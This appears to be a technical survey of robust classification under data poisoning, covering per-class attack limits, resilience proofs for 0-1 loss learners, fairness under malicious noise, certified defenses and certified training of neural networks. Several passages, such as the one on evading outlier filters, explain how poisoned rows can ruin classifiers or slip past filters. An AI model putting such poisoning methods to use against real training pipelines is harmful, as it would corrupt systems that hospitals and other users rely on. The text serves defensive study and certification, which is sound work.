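When the true rule changes over time, the unavoidable extra error under Massart noise also stays close to that under class-independent noise. *Efficiently Learning Drifting Halfspaces with Massart Noise* (2026) studies linear rules that change on a small fraction Δ of cases from one row to the next. When the flip rate stays well below one half, the extra error under either kind of noise is on the order of √(dΔ), apart from logarithmic factors, where d is the VC dimension. Under adversarial label noise, it is on the order of the cube root of dΔ. With d = 10 and Δ = 0.00001, these are 1 percent and 4.6 percent, ignoring constants.

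*Robust Minimax Boosting with Performance Guarantees* (2025) lets the probability of a label flip take any value from 0 to 1 and depend on both the case and its class. Any guarantee for this model must weaken as the noise grows, because the model includes tables in which every label is flipped with probability 1/2.

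## Separate attack limits for positive and negative rows

A spammer can write any amount of spam but cannot change the ordinary emails that other people send. In a hospital, a hacked device may have supplied 12 of 25 negative rows (48 percent) but only two of 75 positive rows (about 3 percent). A single attack rate of 14 percent would hide this difference.

### Attack probabilities for each class

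Biggio, Fumera and Roli (2014), in *Security Evaluation of Pattern Classifiers under Attack*, describe a way to test classifiers against simulated attacks before anyone deploys them. Their procedure draws each row's true class y first. It then decides whether the attacker controls the row, with an attack probability that depends on y. Finally it draws the features, either from the clean distribution or from the attacker's. The features in class y therefore follow the mixture

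p(x | y) = p(x | y, attack) · p(attack | y) + p(x | y, no attack) · p(no attack | y).

The paper's examples use the most extreme attack probabilities, zero for legitimate cases and one for malicious cases. In the spam example, the attacker alters only the emails that an already trained filter sorts. In the example with corrupted training data, a network monitor learns what normal traffic looks like from packets presumed harmless. The attacker cannot alter other people's packets but can add malicious ones, up to half of the training data.

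Biggio and colleagues compared two settings of this monitor, one of which followed individual training packets more closely. That setting did slightly better on clean data but fell behind once about 1 percent of the training packets came from the attacker. The other setting's performance hardly changed until the attacker's share passed 30 percent. Such a test covers only the attacks that the designer thinks of simulating, whereas a guarantee has to cover every attack within some limit.

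### The bounded feature attack

In Park and colleagues' bounded feature attack, the attacker can change the features of at most α₊ of the N₊ positive rows and at most α₋ of the N₋ negative rows in any way. The learner does not know either limit.

They rate a learner by the highest worst-class error that any such attack can cause on any clean table that has the given class sizes and that some linear classifier fits perfectly. If this error equals 1, an attack can make the learner misclassify an entire class, and they call the learner perfectly attackable. If it is below 1, they call the learner resilient. Resilience is a weak requirement, since a learner meets it by always classifying at least one positive and one negative row correctly.

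### One changed row and a convex loss

Learners that minimize a convex loss, such as support vector machines, fail this test if the attacker can change a single row. Suppose the table has one feature, with all 75 positives at 0 and all 25 negatives at 1. The attacker moves one positive row to 100.

A linear score that is positive at 0 and negative at 1 is far below zero at 100, so the moved row has a very large hinge loss. The learner can reduce that loss by shrinking all its scores, but scores near zero give a loss of about 1 on every row, so the total loss for the correct rule never drops below 100. The rule "everything is positive" with a constant score of 1 has a loss of 2 on each of the 25 negatives, or 50 in total, so the learner rejects the correct rule. Every other linear rule misclassifies either all the original positives or all the original negatives.

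The proof by Park and colleagues uses the same arrangement of three points on a line. It works for every convex loss they consider, because the attacker can make the loss on one row as large as necessary by moving that row further away. They leave out the penalty on large feature weights that support vector machines normally include, but it would not help in this example because "everything is positive" puts no weight on the feature.

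### Where the 0-1 loss fails

With the 0-1 loss, the correct rule has a loss of only 1 in the same table, however far the row moves, so the attacker has to change many more rows. Park and colleagues prove that an attack can still ruin a whole class if it changes at least half of the rows in either class, or if the total number of changed rows reaches the size of either class.

Their test on artificial data shows why the total matters. The table had 20 positives and 80 negatives, and the attack moved 24 negatives in among the positives. The correct rule then disagrees with about 24 rows, whereas a rule that labels every row negative disagrees with only 20. The learner misclassified every positive, although the attacker changed fewer than a third of the negatives and none of the positives.

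These conditions are sufficient for an attack to succeed, but not necessary. In the table with 75 positives and 25 negatives, all positives start at one point on a line and all negatives at another. The attacker can succeed with 21 changes by moving 16 positives beyond the negatives and five negatives beyond the positives.

| Group, in order along the line | Rows after the attack | Correct rule | Rival rule |
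|---|---|---|---|
| Far left | 5 moved negatives | Wrong | Right |
| Left | 59 positives | Right | Right |
| Right | 20 negatives | Right | Wrong |
| Far right | 16 moved positives | Wrong | Right |

The correct rule disagrees with 21 rows. The rival rule classifies everything as positive except the group on the far left. It disagrees with 20 rows and misclassifies all 25 original negatives.

In general, the attack can ruin the negative class when

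α₊ + 2α₋ ≥ N₋,

and the positive class when 2α₊ + α₋ ≥ N₊. Below both limits the learner is safe. The correct rule disagrees with at most α₊ + α₋ rows, so the learned rule does too. At worst, all of those are untouched negatives, and the α₋ changed negatives were also on the wrong side before the attack. That makes at most α₊ + 2α₋ wrong negatives, which is fewer than N₋.

### Requiring a majority in each class

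Park and colleagues fix this weakness by restricting the learner to linear rules that get more than half of the positive rows and more than half of the negative rows right. Among these rules, the learner still minimizes the 0-1 loss. In the artificial table, this excludes "everything is negative". Since the attacker changed no positives, the learner gets at most nine of the 20 positives wrong.

This learner is resilient as long as the attacker changes fewer than half of the rows in each class. The proof has two steps:

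1. The correct rule disagrees only with changed rows, which are fewer than half of each class. It therefore meets the condition, so the learner always has at least one rule to choose from.
2. Whatever rule the learner chooses, it is wrong on fewer than half of the rows in each class of the corrupted table. Restoring the original rows adds fewer than half again, so the total stays below the size of the class.

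If no linear rule meets the condition, the learner can raise an alarm, because either the attacker has changed at least half of a class or no linear rule fitted the clean table.

Any such learner can withstand at most half. Suppose the data lie on a line, with the negatives at one point and half of the positives on each side. The attacker may have moved either the left group or the right group. A linear rule that labels both outer groups positive must also label the negatives between them positive. Any other linear rule mislabels at least one outer group, which may be where all the positives started. Park and colleagues prove this limit for learners that minimize a loss, but the argument applies to every learner that outputs a linear rule. It does not apply to curved boundaries, since a curved rule could label both outer groups positive and the middle one negative.

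### How large the error can get

Resilience only means that the error stays below 100 percent. The theorem that gives the size of the error combines two limits on how many negatives the learned rule can get wrong in the corrupted table.

- It disagrees with no more rows than the correct rule, so it gets at most α₊ + α₋ negatives wrong.
- It gets a majority of the negatives right, so it gets at most (N₋ − 1)/2 wrong.

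Restoring the changed negatives adds at most α₋ errors. The error rate on the original negatives is therefore at most

min(α₊ + 2α₋, α₋ + (N₋ − 1)/2) / N₋.

The bound for positives is the same with the signs exchanged, and the bound on the worst-class error is the larger of the two.

Suppose the attacker can change ten of the 75 positives and five of the 25 negatives. The bound for positives is min(25, 47)/75, or 33 percent. For negatives it is min(20, 17)/25, or 68 percent. The negatives, the rarer class, determine the result, even though the attacker can change twice as many positives.

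An attack can reach this bound. The first four groups in the following table lie on a line in the order shown, and the last group lies off it.

| Group | Before the attack | After the attack | Label under the learned rule |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Empty | 5 negatives | Negative |
| 2 | 75 positives | 65 positives | Positive |
| 3 | 17 negatives | 12 negatives | Positive |
| 4 | Empty | 10 positives | Positive |
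| 5 | 8 negatives | 8 negatives | Negative |

The learned rule disagrees with the 12 negatives in group 3, while the correct rule disagrees with the 15 rows in groups 1 and 4. All other linear rules disagree with more rows or fail the majority condition. The learner therefore picks a rule that gets 17 of the 25 original negatives wrong.

### Class limits and a single overall budget

Park and colleagues compare learners by counting the pairs of limits at which an attack can ruin a class. With 75 positives and 25 negatives, there are 1,976 possible pairs, including the pair with no attack.

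| Learner | Limits it withstands | Number of pairs |
|---|---|---|
| Convex loss | No changes at all | 1 |
| 0-1 loss | α₊ + 2α₋ ≤ 24 | 169 |
| 0-1 loss with majority condition | α₊ ≤ 37 and α₋ ≤ 12 | 494 |

If the learner's designer knows only an overall budget, that budget has to stay at 12 rows, with or without the majority condition, because all the changes might fall on negatives. With separate limits, the learner that requires majorities can withstand 37 changed positives and 12 changed negatives, or 49 rows in total. The gain at this extreme is mostly nominal, because the bound is then 74/75, which guarantees only one correct positive and one correct negative.

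The benefit of separate limits is clearer with smaller attacks. If the attacker can change any 15 rows, 13 of them may be negatives, so there is no guarantee for that class. If the limits are ten positives and five negatives, at least eight negatives and 50 positives are classified correctly. The general bound for an overall budget, twice the share of changed rows, allows 30 errors in either case, which could include all 25 negatives.

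Setting these limits requires information from outside the table. If a hospital logs which device produced each row and believes that at most one device is compromised, it can count the positive and negative rows from each device and use the largest count in each class as the limit for that class. This works only if the attacker cannot also alter the log or the diagnoses.

### Minimizing the error in the worse class

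Park and colleagues judge learners by the worst-class error, but their learner minimizes the total number of disagreements. A learner that minimizes the worst-class error on the corrupted table does better. Let ρ be the larger of α₊/N₊ and α₋/N₋. The earlier argument for the factor of two, applied to each class separately, gives a bound of 2ρ, or

2 · max(α₊/N₊, α₋/N₋).

With ten changed positives and five changed negatives, this is 40 percent instead of 68 percent. In the table with five groups, the correct rule has a worst-class error of 20 percent and its rival has 48 percent, so this learner picks the correct rule. The learner needs no majority condition, because its bound is below 1 whenever the attacker changes fewer than half of the rows in each class. Its bound is never higher than the majority learner's.

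No learner that outputs a linear rule can guarantee less than this if there are at least two features. Under the same limits, suppose ten of the 25 negatives belong together on one side of the positives, but the attacker has moved five of them to the opposite side. The learner receives five on each side, in line with the positives, and the data do not determine where all ten belong. The other 15 negatives lie off this line. A linear rule that labels both groups of five negative also labels the positives between them negative. Any other linear rule labels at least one of the groups positive, and if all ten belong there, it gets 40 percent of the negatives wrong.

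### The arrhythmia test

Park and colleagues tested their learner on a public dataset of heart recordings, using 37 positive rows, 49 negative rows and 60 features. One attack moved a single negative row far away. The other moved 16 randomly chosen positives onto negative rows and 21 negatives onto positive rows, which is about 43 percent of each class. The table shows the worst-class error on the original rows, together with the theoretical bound for the majority learner.

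| Changed rows | Support vector machine | 0-1 loss | 0-1 loss with majority condition | Bound for the majority learner |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0% | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| 1 negative | 100% | 2.7% | 2.7% | 4.1% |
| 16 positives and 21 negatives | 100% | 100% | 59.5% | 91.9% |

The results agree with the theory. The error of 2.7 percent is one positive out of 37, and 59.5 percent is 22 out of 37. The larger attack changes 37 rows in total, which equals the number of positives, and under the published condition the plain 0-1 loss can fail at that point. However, the researchers searched for damaging attacks by repeatedly trying random changes, so a cleverer attacker might push the majority learner's error closer to the bound.

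The zeros in the first row are weak evidence of how well the classifiers would do on new patients. A linear rule with 60 features can reproduce more than 99.9 percent of all possible labelings of 86 rows if the rows are in general position (no special alignments or duplicates), so it would probably have fitted random diagnoses perfectly too.

To find the best rule, Park and colleagues solve a mixed-integer linear program. Each row gets a variable zᵢ, which is 1 if the program gives up on that row and 0 otherwise. The program minimizes the sum of the zᵢ subject to

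eᵢ ≥ 1 − yᵢh(xᵢ),

−δzᵢ ≤ eᵢ ≤ δzᵢ.

If zᵢ is 0, eᵢ must also be 0, so the row must be on the correct side with a score of at least 1. If zᵢ is 1, the row may miss this target by up to δ, where δ is 1,000. Two more constraints keep the sum of the zᵢ in each class below half the number of rows in that class.

Solving the program can take time that grows exponentially with the number of rows, so the researchers used only 20 percent of the data.

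The constant δ also brings back some of the weakness of convex losses. In the example with positives at 0 and negatives at 1, the correct rule must score at least 1 at position 0 and at most −1 at position 1. Its score at position M is at most 1 − 2M, which misses the target by at least 2M. If the attacker moves one positive beyond 500, the miss exceeds 1,000, and the program has no solution. The proofs assume that the learner minimizes the 0-1 loss exactly, so their guarantees apply to a program with a fixed δ only if δ is large enough for the corrupted table.

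### Whether the model includes label errors

Park and colleagues say that their model includes malicious noise and both common models of random label noise. For malicious noise, this is right in the two-source setting of Kearns and Li, where the attacker controls only the features, as long as the random number of corrupted rows stays below the limits. With 25 negatives and a rate of 10 percent, the chance that the attacker corrupts 13 or more of them is less than one in a million. At 40 percent, the chance is about 15 percent, although the attacker corrupts only ten on average.

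The claim fails if the attacker can also change labels. Park and colleagues argue that an attacker can imitate a label error by giving a positive row the features of a negative case. But this leaves the class sizes unchanged, while a real label error changes them, for example from 75 positives and 25 negatives to 76 and 24. Their formal definition fixes only the total number of rows, but their proofs divide the errors before and after the attack by the same class size.

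This gap can break the guarantee. Suppose 20 of the 25 negatives lie between the positives and the other five negatives, and the attacker relabels those 20 as positive. The learner then chooses a linear rule that fits the corrupted table perfectly but misclassifies 80 percent of the original negatives. Under the definition, this attack counts as 20 new positive rows and no new negative ones, so the formula gives a bound of only 53 percent.

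Part of the result still holds if α₊ and α₋ count rows by their original class and the attacker may replace both features and labels. The correct rule still disagrees with at most α₊ + α₋ rows, so the learned rule misclassifies at most α₊ + 2α₋ of the original negatives. For ten positives and five negatives, the error bound rises from 68 to 80 percent. The published theorem covers class-conditional label noise only when the same number of labels happen to flip in each direction.

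### The comparison with Kearns and Li

Park and colleagues show the advantage of their bound with an example of 50 positives and 50 negatives, with ten corrupted rows in each class. They point out that the threshold of Kearns and Li rules out 90 percent accuracy at corruption rates above 9.1 percent, but argue that it doesn't establish what accuracy is possible at 20 percent, the rate in this example. Their own theorem limits the error at that rate to 60 percent, so the learner gets at least 40 percent of each class right.

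The comparison is unfair in two respects. First, the threshold ε/(1 + ε) applies to every target error ε, so at a rate of 20 percent, no learner with fixed answers can guarantee an error below 25 percent. Second, Kearns and Li also have a positive result for rates below ε/4. At 20 percent, a learner with enough rows can guarantee any target error above 80 percent on new cases.

The figure of 25 percent is a lower limit on the error of every learner when chance selects the rows, while 60 percent is an upper limit for one learner when the attacker selects them. When the attacker selects ten of 50 rows in each class, the lowest error that a linear rule can guarantee on the original rows is 40 percent, which agrees with the factor of two for chosen rows. The learner that minimizes the worst-class error achieves this. The remaining 20 points in the bound of 60 percent come from the choice of learner.

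### The value of a bound on training error

An error of 60 percent in one class is worse than tossing a coin, which gets about half of each class right without any data. The learned rule is still informative, because it gets at most 40 of the 100 original rows wrong in total. If it misclassifies 30 of the 50 positives, it misclassifies at most ten of the 50 negatives. But someone who cares only about the worse class would do better to toss a coin. The best possible bound for linear rules, 2ρ, is below 50 percent only if the attacker changes less than a quarter of the rows in each class.

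All these bounds concern error on the original training rows, whereas a hospital cares about error on future patients. Park and colleagues expect the two errors to be connected but leave part of that connection unproven. Standard learning theory supplies the missing part if the clean rows are a random sample. Its sampling bounds hold for all rules in the class at once, including whichever rule the attacker makes the learner choose.

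For a finite class of M rules, with probability at least 1 − δ, the error on new cases in each class exceeds the error on the n clean rows of that class by at most

√(ln(2M/δ)/(2n)).

For conjunctions of up to ten features at 95 percent confidence, an allowance of five percentage points requires about 2,900 rows in each class. With only 25 negatives, the allowance is 54 points, so a bound of 68 percent on the training rows guarantees nothing about new negatives. Guarantees are therefore weaker for a rare class, both because a few changes corrupt a large share of its rows and because so few rows provide little evidence even without an attack.

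### Small groups under a common rate

The same problem arises for small groups within the classes. *Fairness-Aware PAC Learning from Corrupted Data* (Konstantinov and Lampert, 2021) studies malicious noise in tables where each row also records membership in a majority or a minority. The noise rate r is the same for both groups, and the attacker can falsify a row's group as well as its features and label. The paper measures unfairness as the difference between the rates at which the classifier accepts members of the two groups, for example for a job.

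Their lower bound uses the method of induced distributions. Suppose there are 1,000 clean rows, 950 from the majority and 50 from the minority, and four types of applicants. The learner has to choose between a rule that accepts types 1 and 3 and a rule that accepts types 1 and 4.

| Type | Clean rows | Rows added by the attacker |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 925 qualified, majority | None |
| 2 | 25 unqualified, minority | None |
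| 3 | 25 qualified, minority | 25 unqualified, majority |
| 4 | 25 unqualified, majority | 25 qualified, minority |

The attacker supplies 50 of 1,050 rows, or 4.8 percent. Types 3 and 4 now look the same, and the data would not change if the clean and added rows switched roles. The learner therefore picks the wrong rule at least half the time under one of the two possible truths. In the case shown, the right rule accepts 97 percent of the majority and 50 percent of the minority. The wrong rule accepts all of the majority and none of the minority, yet it decides correctly for 95 percent of all applicants.

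If the minority makes up a share P of the population, the attacker can raise the difference in acceptance rates by

r/(2P(1 − P)(1 − r)),

up to a maximum of 1. At a rate of 1 percent, this is two percentage points for groups of equal size and almost 11 points for a minority of 5 percent. Konstantinov and Lampert prove a similar result for a second measure, which compares acceptance rates only among qualified applicants. There the harm depends on the share of the population that is both qualified and in the minority.

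In another construction, the attacker causes nearly the same harm while the learner's rule stays as accurate as possible. The rule is unnecessarily unfair by up to r/(2P), or ten points in the same example, and a check of overall accuracy would not reveal the attack. Zhao and Lao's *Towards Class-Oriented Poisoning Attacks Against Neural Networks* includes a practical attack with a related goal, which aims to make an image classifier fail on a chosen class while its accuracy on the others stays high. That attack targets one class, but the limits on what the attacker can change are the same for every class.

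Konstantinov and Lampert also give learners whose unfairness is of the same order, r/P, when the table is large, but the constants are too big for most practical purposes. For the learner that handles accuracy and fairness separately, the bound on the added unfairness is 8r/(P/3 + r), which is below 1 only if r is less than P/21. So for a minority of 5 percent, the attacker must control less than 0.24 percent of the rows. This learner also needs r and P as inputs, and the proof assumes that one rule is best for both accuracy and fairness.

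In some work on fair learning, the attacker chooses which rows to corrupt. According to *On the Vulnerability of Fairness Constrained Learning to Malicious Noise* (2023), Celis and colleagues mainly study nasty noise and assume a minimum size for each group. This minimum limits the share of a group that a given number of changes can corrupt.

Separate limits for each group would restrict the attacker more directly than a single overall limit. If a minority makes up 5 percent of the population, an attacker who can replace 1 percent of all rows can supply about 17 percent of the minority's rows by presenting every replacement as a minority member. A limit of 1 percent within each group would prevent this, but only if the attacker cannot change which group a row belongs to.

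## Limits on how far a corrupted row can move

An attacker can ruin a support vector machine by moving a single row, but only if the row can move far enough. Many measurements have natural limits, so a program can, for example, reject a body temperature of 400 degrees before training starts. An attacker model can include such limits by restricting corrupted rows to a permitted region or to within some distance of their original positions.

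### How a permitted region protects convex losses

In the earlier table with one feature, 75 positives are at 0 and 25 negatives are at 1. The attacker moves one positive to position M. The correct rule, with the score 1 − 2x, has a hinge loss of 2M on the moved row and zero loss on every other row. The rule "everything is positive" has a total loss of 50. The support vector machine therefore keeps the correct rule as long as M is below 25, so a program that rejects values above 10 would stop this attack. It would not stop an attacker who moves five positives to position 6, because their losses under the correct rule add up to 60.

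The same reasoning works with any number of features. Suppose every feature vector has a norm (length) of at most R, and the learner considers only weight vectors with a norm of at most B. All scores then lie between −BR and BR, so a row's hinge loss lies between 0 and 1 + BR. Changing k of N rows shifts any classifier's average loss by at most

s = k(1 + BR)/N.

The corruption can lower the learned classifier's measured average loss by up to s and raise the best classifier's by up to s. On the clean table, the learned classifier's average loss is therefore at most 2s above the lowest possible. Limiting the weights alone would not be enough, because BR grows without limit if R does.

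For example, suppose there are 1,000 rows with R = 1, and every clean row lies at least 0.25 from the true boundary, which passes through the origin. A weight vector with a norm of 1/0.25 = 4 then gives every clean row a loss of zero. If the attacker changes ten rows, s is 10 × 5/1,000 = 0.05, so the learned classifier's average loss on the clean rows is at most 0.1. Every misclassified row has a hinge loss of at least 1, so the classifier gets at most 10 percent of the clean rows wrong.

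With the 0-1 loss, the corresponding bound is 2 percent. The bound with the hinge loss is five times as large, but the learner can minimize the hinge loss quickly. Both bounds apply only to the overall error.

### Many small moves or a few large ones

An intruder who forges ten records can put them anywhere in the permitted region, whereas a badly calibrated sensor shifts every record slightly.

If a row moves by a distance ρ and keeps its label, its score and hinge loss each change by at most Bρ. With B = 4, moving all 1,000 rows by 0.01 changes the average loss by at most 0.04. Moving only ten of them by 1 each gives the same bound, because it depends only on the total distance moved.

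For small shifts, some learners have a much better guarantee. A maximum-margin classifier is a support vector machine that must classify every training row correctly and keep its boundary as far as possible from the nearest one. Suppose every clean row lies at least γ from the true boundary and no row moves by more than ρ. The true rule fits the corrupted table with a margin of at least γ − ρ, so the learned rule does too. Moving the rows back reduces this margin by at most ρ, leaving at least γ − 2ρ. If ρ is less than γ/2, the learned rule therefore classifies every clean row correctly, even if the attacker moved all of them.

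With γ = 0.25, each row can move by up to 0.125. If the attacker shifts all 100 features equally, each value can change by only 0.0125, because the distance grows with the square root of the number of features.

The same learner has no protection against a single large move. If the attacker moves one positive row into the middle of the negatives, no linear rule classifies every row correctly, so the maximum-margin classifier does not exist.

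A guarantee against small shifts of all rows covers a few arbitrary replacements only if the permitted shift is as large as the whole region and the labels stay correct. A guarantee against k replaced rows covers small shifts of up to k rows if they stay in the region, but covers shifts of the whole table only if k equals the number of rows. *Abstract Gradient Training* compares several kinds of change to the same number of rows and finds the weakest guarantees for arbitrary substitution, because substitution includes all the other changes.

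### Certificates for outlier removal

The factor 1 + BR assumes the worst possible row and the worst possible classifier. Steinhardt, Koh and Liang (2017), in *Certified Defenses for Data Poisoning Attacks*, calculated a tighter bound for particular datasets. In their model, the attacker adds false rows amounting to a fraction ε of the clean ones. The learner discards every row outside a permitted region and minimizes the hinge loss on the rest. For any classifier with weights w in the allowed range, the learner's loss on the clean data is at most

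clean loss of w + ε × (largest loss of w anywhere in the region).

This holds because the clean loss can't exceed the combined loss on clean and false rows, and the learner's combined loss is no larger than that of w. The bound has no factor of two because the attacker adds rows without removing any clean ones. In the example with 1,000 rows, adding ten false rows could raise the average clean loss to at most 0.05, compared with 0.1 for replacing ten.

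The algorithm searches for the lowest bound by repeatedly selecting the permitted row with the highest loss under the current classifier and adjusting the classifier to that row. The selected rows form an attack. If this attack does nearly as much damage as the bound allows, the bound is close to the best possible.

The proof assumes that training loss is close to test loss and that discarding unusual clean rows does not change the result much. The calculation also needs the clean data, so it can test a defense before deployment but cannot certify a classifier already trained on suspect data.

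Steinhardt and colleagues tested a filter that discards rows too far from the center of their class, both in total distance and along the line between the two centers. At first they gave the filter the true centers. With 30 percent false rows added, they certified an error of at most 7 percent for telling the handwritten digits 1 and 7 apart, and 10 percent for telling photographs of dogs from fish. The strongest attack they found caused an error of 4 percent. On IMDB movie reviews, adding 3 percent false reviews raised the error from 12 to 23 percent. The reviews have 89,527 word features, many of them irrelevant, so a false review can differ from real ones in many ways and still pass the filter.

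Real filters have to estimate the class centers from the poisoned table, so the attacker can influence where the permitted region lies and the region no longer limits the attacker fully. With up to 5 percent false rows, the digits were still safe. With 30 percent, the attacker could raise the error on the digits from 1 to 40 percent, because the false rows pulled the estimated center of their class, and the permitted region with it, toward themselves.

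Later attacks evaded other common filters. A filter that removes isolated rows will keep a tight cluster of false rows, because each one has close neighbors. An attacker can evade a filter that removes high-loss rows by choosing a bad classifier that fits most of the clean data, then adding false rows that fit that classifier well.

### Why some datasets are easier to poison

Suya, Zhang and colleagues (2023), in *What Distributions are Robust to Indiscriminate Poisoning Attacks for Linear Learners?*, examined why the same attacks do much more damage on some datasets than on others. They ran four leading attacks against support vector machines with no filter on the training data. The attacker added 3 percent false rows, whose values were limited only by what the application allows, such as the range of possible pixel values.

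| Dataset | Increase in test error, in percentage points |
|---|---|
| Digits 1 and 7 | Less than 4 |
| Digits 6 and 9 | Less than 4 |
| Dogs and fish | About 9 |
| Enron emails, spam or not | More than 30 |

The four attacks mostly did similar damage on the same dataset. The error before the attack (the clean error) was a poor guide to how much damage they did. When Suya and colleagues removed the 3 percent of Enron emails closest to the decision boundary, the clean error became the lowest of all the datasets tested, but the attacks still raised the error by more than 30 points. None of the attacks was effective on the Adult dataset, which had the highest clean error.

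A dataset that resists known attacks may still be vulnerable to a stronger one, so the team also analyzed the best possible attack. They found this attack for classes that follow Gaussian distributions along a single feature, and derived an upper bound on the damage for general distributions. A dataset is harder to poison if the classes are far apart, each class varies little, and the region where the attacker may place points is small, all measured along the direction the classifier uses to separate the classes.

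In the one-feature example with the negatives at 1, a single moved positive has to go beyond 25 to ruin the classifier. If the negatives are at 2, the correct rule needs only half the slope, so its loss on the moved row is halved and the attacker has to go beyond 50. Doubling the separation therefore offsets doubling the size of the region. The spread of each class also matters, because rows near the boundary already have some loss under the correct rule, so that rule has a smaller advantage for the attacker to overcome.

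These factors largely explain the measured differences. They also suggest that a designer can improve robustness by choosing features that separate the classes better, as well as by filtering rows. The analysis covers only linear classifiers and attackers who add rows to raise the overall error. It does not cover attacks on a single chosen case.

### Replacements and small shifts together

A table can contain a few forged records and small measurement errors in all the others. For the hinge loss, the two bounds simply add up. If the attacker replaces a fraction α of the rows and moves the rest by at most ρ, the average loss changes by at most

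α(1 + BR) + (1 − α)Bρ.

With B = 4, R = 1, α = 1 percent and ρ = 0.01, this is about 0.09. The learned classifier's average clean loss is then at most 0.18 above the lowest possible.

Bennouna, Lucas and Van Parys (2023), in *Certified Robust Neural Networks*, combine the two kinds of corruption in a training method for neural networks. The attacker replaces up to a fraction α of the training rows, and the small shifts affect the cases the network later has to classify. To compare two datasets, the method pairs their rows so that as few pairs as possible differ by more than the permitted shift, then calculates the share that do. If that share is 1 percent, replacing one row in 100 and shifting the others within the permitted limit can turn one dataset into the other.

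The method considers every distribution of test cases that is compatible with the corrupted table under these limits, plus an allowance r for sampling error. It then minimizes the highest average loss over all of them. With n training rows, this loss is an upper bound on the real test loss with probability at least

1 − e^(−rn + O(1)),

where O(1) stands for a term that does not grow with n. With r = 0.001 and 10,000 rows, e^(−rn) is about 0.005 percent, but the extra term can multiply this by a constant. The loss function itself must be bounded, for the same reason that the hinge loss needs limits on R and B.

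The allowance for sampling error matters because protection against small shifts can make overfitting worse. Adversarial training, the usual defense, trains the network on the most damaging permitted shift of each row. Bennouna and colleagues prove that this widens the gap between training loss and test loss. In their experiments on handwritten digits and small photographs, their method did better than adversarial training, Levine and Feizi's voting method, and combinations of such defenses. They chose α, r and the permitted shift by validation, but the guarantee holds only if the chosen values cover the actual corruption.

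### Certified training of neural networks

The hinge-loss bound relies on the learner finding the classifier with the lowest loss, which is not generally possible for neural networks. Researchers instead follow the training steps and calculate which parameters an attack could produce.

*Certified Robustness to Data Poisoning in Gradient-Based Training* describes an algorithm that keeps a lower and an upper limit for every parameter. Each training step subtracts a multiple of the average gradient, the direction in which the loss rises fastest. The algorithm calculates how far an attacker could push this average by changing up to n rows, and widens the limits accordingly. The number n applies to each batch of rows, not to the whole table. After training, the algorithm certifies a prediction if the predicted class has the highest score for every combination of parameters within the limits.

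The main experiment used retinal scans. The researchers first trained a network to tell healthy from diseased eyes without any examples of one disease, drusen. They then retrained its last layer on batches of 6,000 scans, half of which showed drusen and might be corrupted.

| Permitted corruption in each batch | Certified result |
|---|---|
| About 500 scans, with each pixel value shifted by up to 0.02 | Accuracy bound falls to the level of the original network |
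| 600 wrong labels (20 percent of the drusen scans) | Accuracy bound falls to the level of the original network |
| No corrupted scans in training, but test pixels shifted by up to 0.009 | Certified accuracy falls below 50 percent |

The certificate therefore stops guaranteeing any benefit from retraining once more than about 500 scans are shifted. The last row shows that certification against shifts at test time can fail even if the training data are clean.

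On household electricity data, the same method gave a useful limit on the prediction error even when all 10,000 rows could shift slightly. It does worse with wrong labels. In a small two-class test, five wrong labels widened the limits about as much as small shifts in 200 rows. For handwritten digits with wrong labels, voting always gave stronger certificates but took about 20 hours, while this method took a few seconds.

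Tracking each parameter separately exaggerates the attacker's power. Suppose a parameter w lies between 0.9 and 1.1, and the training step subtracts half of w. The true result lies between 0.45 and 0.55. The algorithm subtracts the largest possible half, 0.55, from the smallest w, and the smallest half, 0.45, from the largest w, so it reports a range from 0.35 to 0.65. The calculated range grows by half with each step even though the true range halves, so after ten steps the calculated range would be more than 11 wide.

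*FullCert* (2024) uses intervals like these to certify a network against bounded changes to both the training data and the test case. In *MIBP-Cert*, Lorenz, Kwiatkowska and Fritz (2024) point out that the growing intervals can make training diverge. They instead solve an exact optimization problem for each training step, which would give the correct range of 0.45 to 0.55 in the example. Between steps, they still keep only separate limits for each parameter.

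*Abstract Gradient Training* measures how much precision this loses. The test used 128 points in two crescent-shaped classes, a ten-parameter classifier, and an attacker who could flip one label. The total width is the sum of the ten parameter ranges.

| Calculation | Total width | Time |
|---|---|---|
| Intervals, one step at a time | 339.7 | 2.2 seconds |
| Exact, one step at a time | 198.5 | 290 seconds |
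| Exact, all 14 steps together | 15.3 | 54 minutes |

Trying every possible label flip confirmed that the smallest ranges were correct, so more than 95 percent of the width from the interval method was an artifact of the calculation. Solving each step exactly removed less than half of this excess. Solving all the steps together exactly is feasible only for very small problems.

Optimization can also handle more detailed attacker models. For example, Lorenz and colleagues can require that rows of one class remain unchanged, which fits the spammer who can alter spam but not other people's emails. They can also require that values only increase, or limit the number of changed entries, but the limit on entries works only if every training step uses the full table.

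### Unknown ranges and tampering after the check

Park and colleagues doubted that cutting off extreme values during preprocessing would be an effective defense. The true range of a feature is often unknown, and an attacker may be able to tamper with the data after this step.

Checking values just before they are used can solve the timing problem. If a hospital's devices check their readings, an intruder in the data center can change the readings afterward. If the training program instead cuts off extreme values immediately before it computes the loss, the intruder would have to alter the program's memory to get past the limit. An attacker who can do that can also replace the finished classifier, and no assumption about the training data would help against that.

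The learner can also limit each row's influence without knowing the range of the features. *Certified Robustness to Data Poisoning in Gradient-Based Training* clips each row's gradient at a chosen value κ. Replacing one row in a batch of b then changes the average gradient for each parameter by at most 2κ/b, however extreme the new values are. With κ = 0.05 and a batch of 10,000 rows, 100 replaced rows can shift this average by at most 0.001 in one step.

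Another option is to set a generous range, but this weakens the hinge-loss guarantee. If R is 10 instead of 1 in the example with 1,000 rows, the factor 1 + BR rises from 5 to 41. Ten changed rows could then cause an error of up to 82 percent. With 100,000 rows, the same ten changes could cause an error of at most 0.82 percent.

If the learner knows that at most k rows are corrupt, it can estimate a safe range from the table itself. For k = 10, it can cap each column at its 11th-largest value. At least one of the 11 largest values comes from an untouched row, so the cap cannot be higher than the largest true value. The attacker can lower the cap at most to the 21st-largest true value, by replacing the ten largest with small ones. The lower end of the range works the same way. Capping changes at most ten values per column at each end, but those could be the most informative. If the only ten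 patients with a rare disease have the ten highest readings, the cap gives all of them the same reading as the 11th patient, who is healthy.
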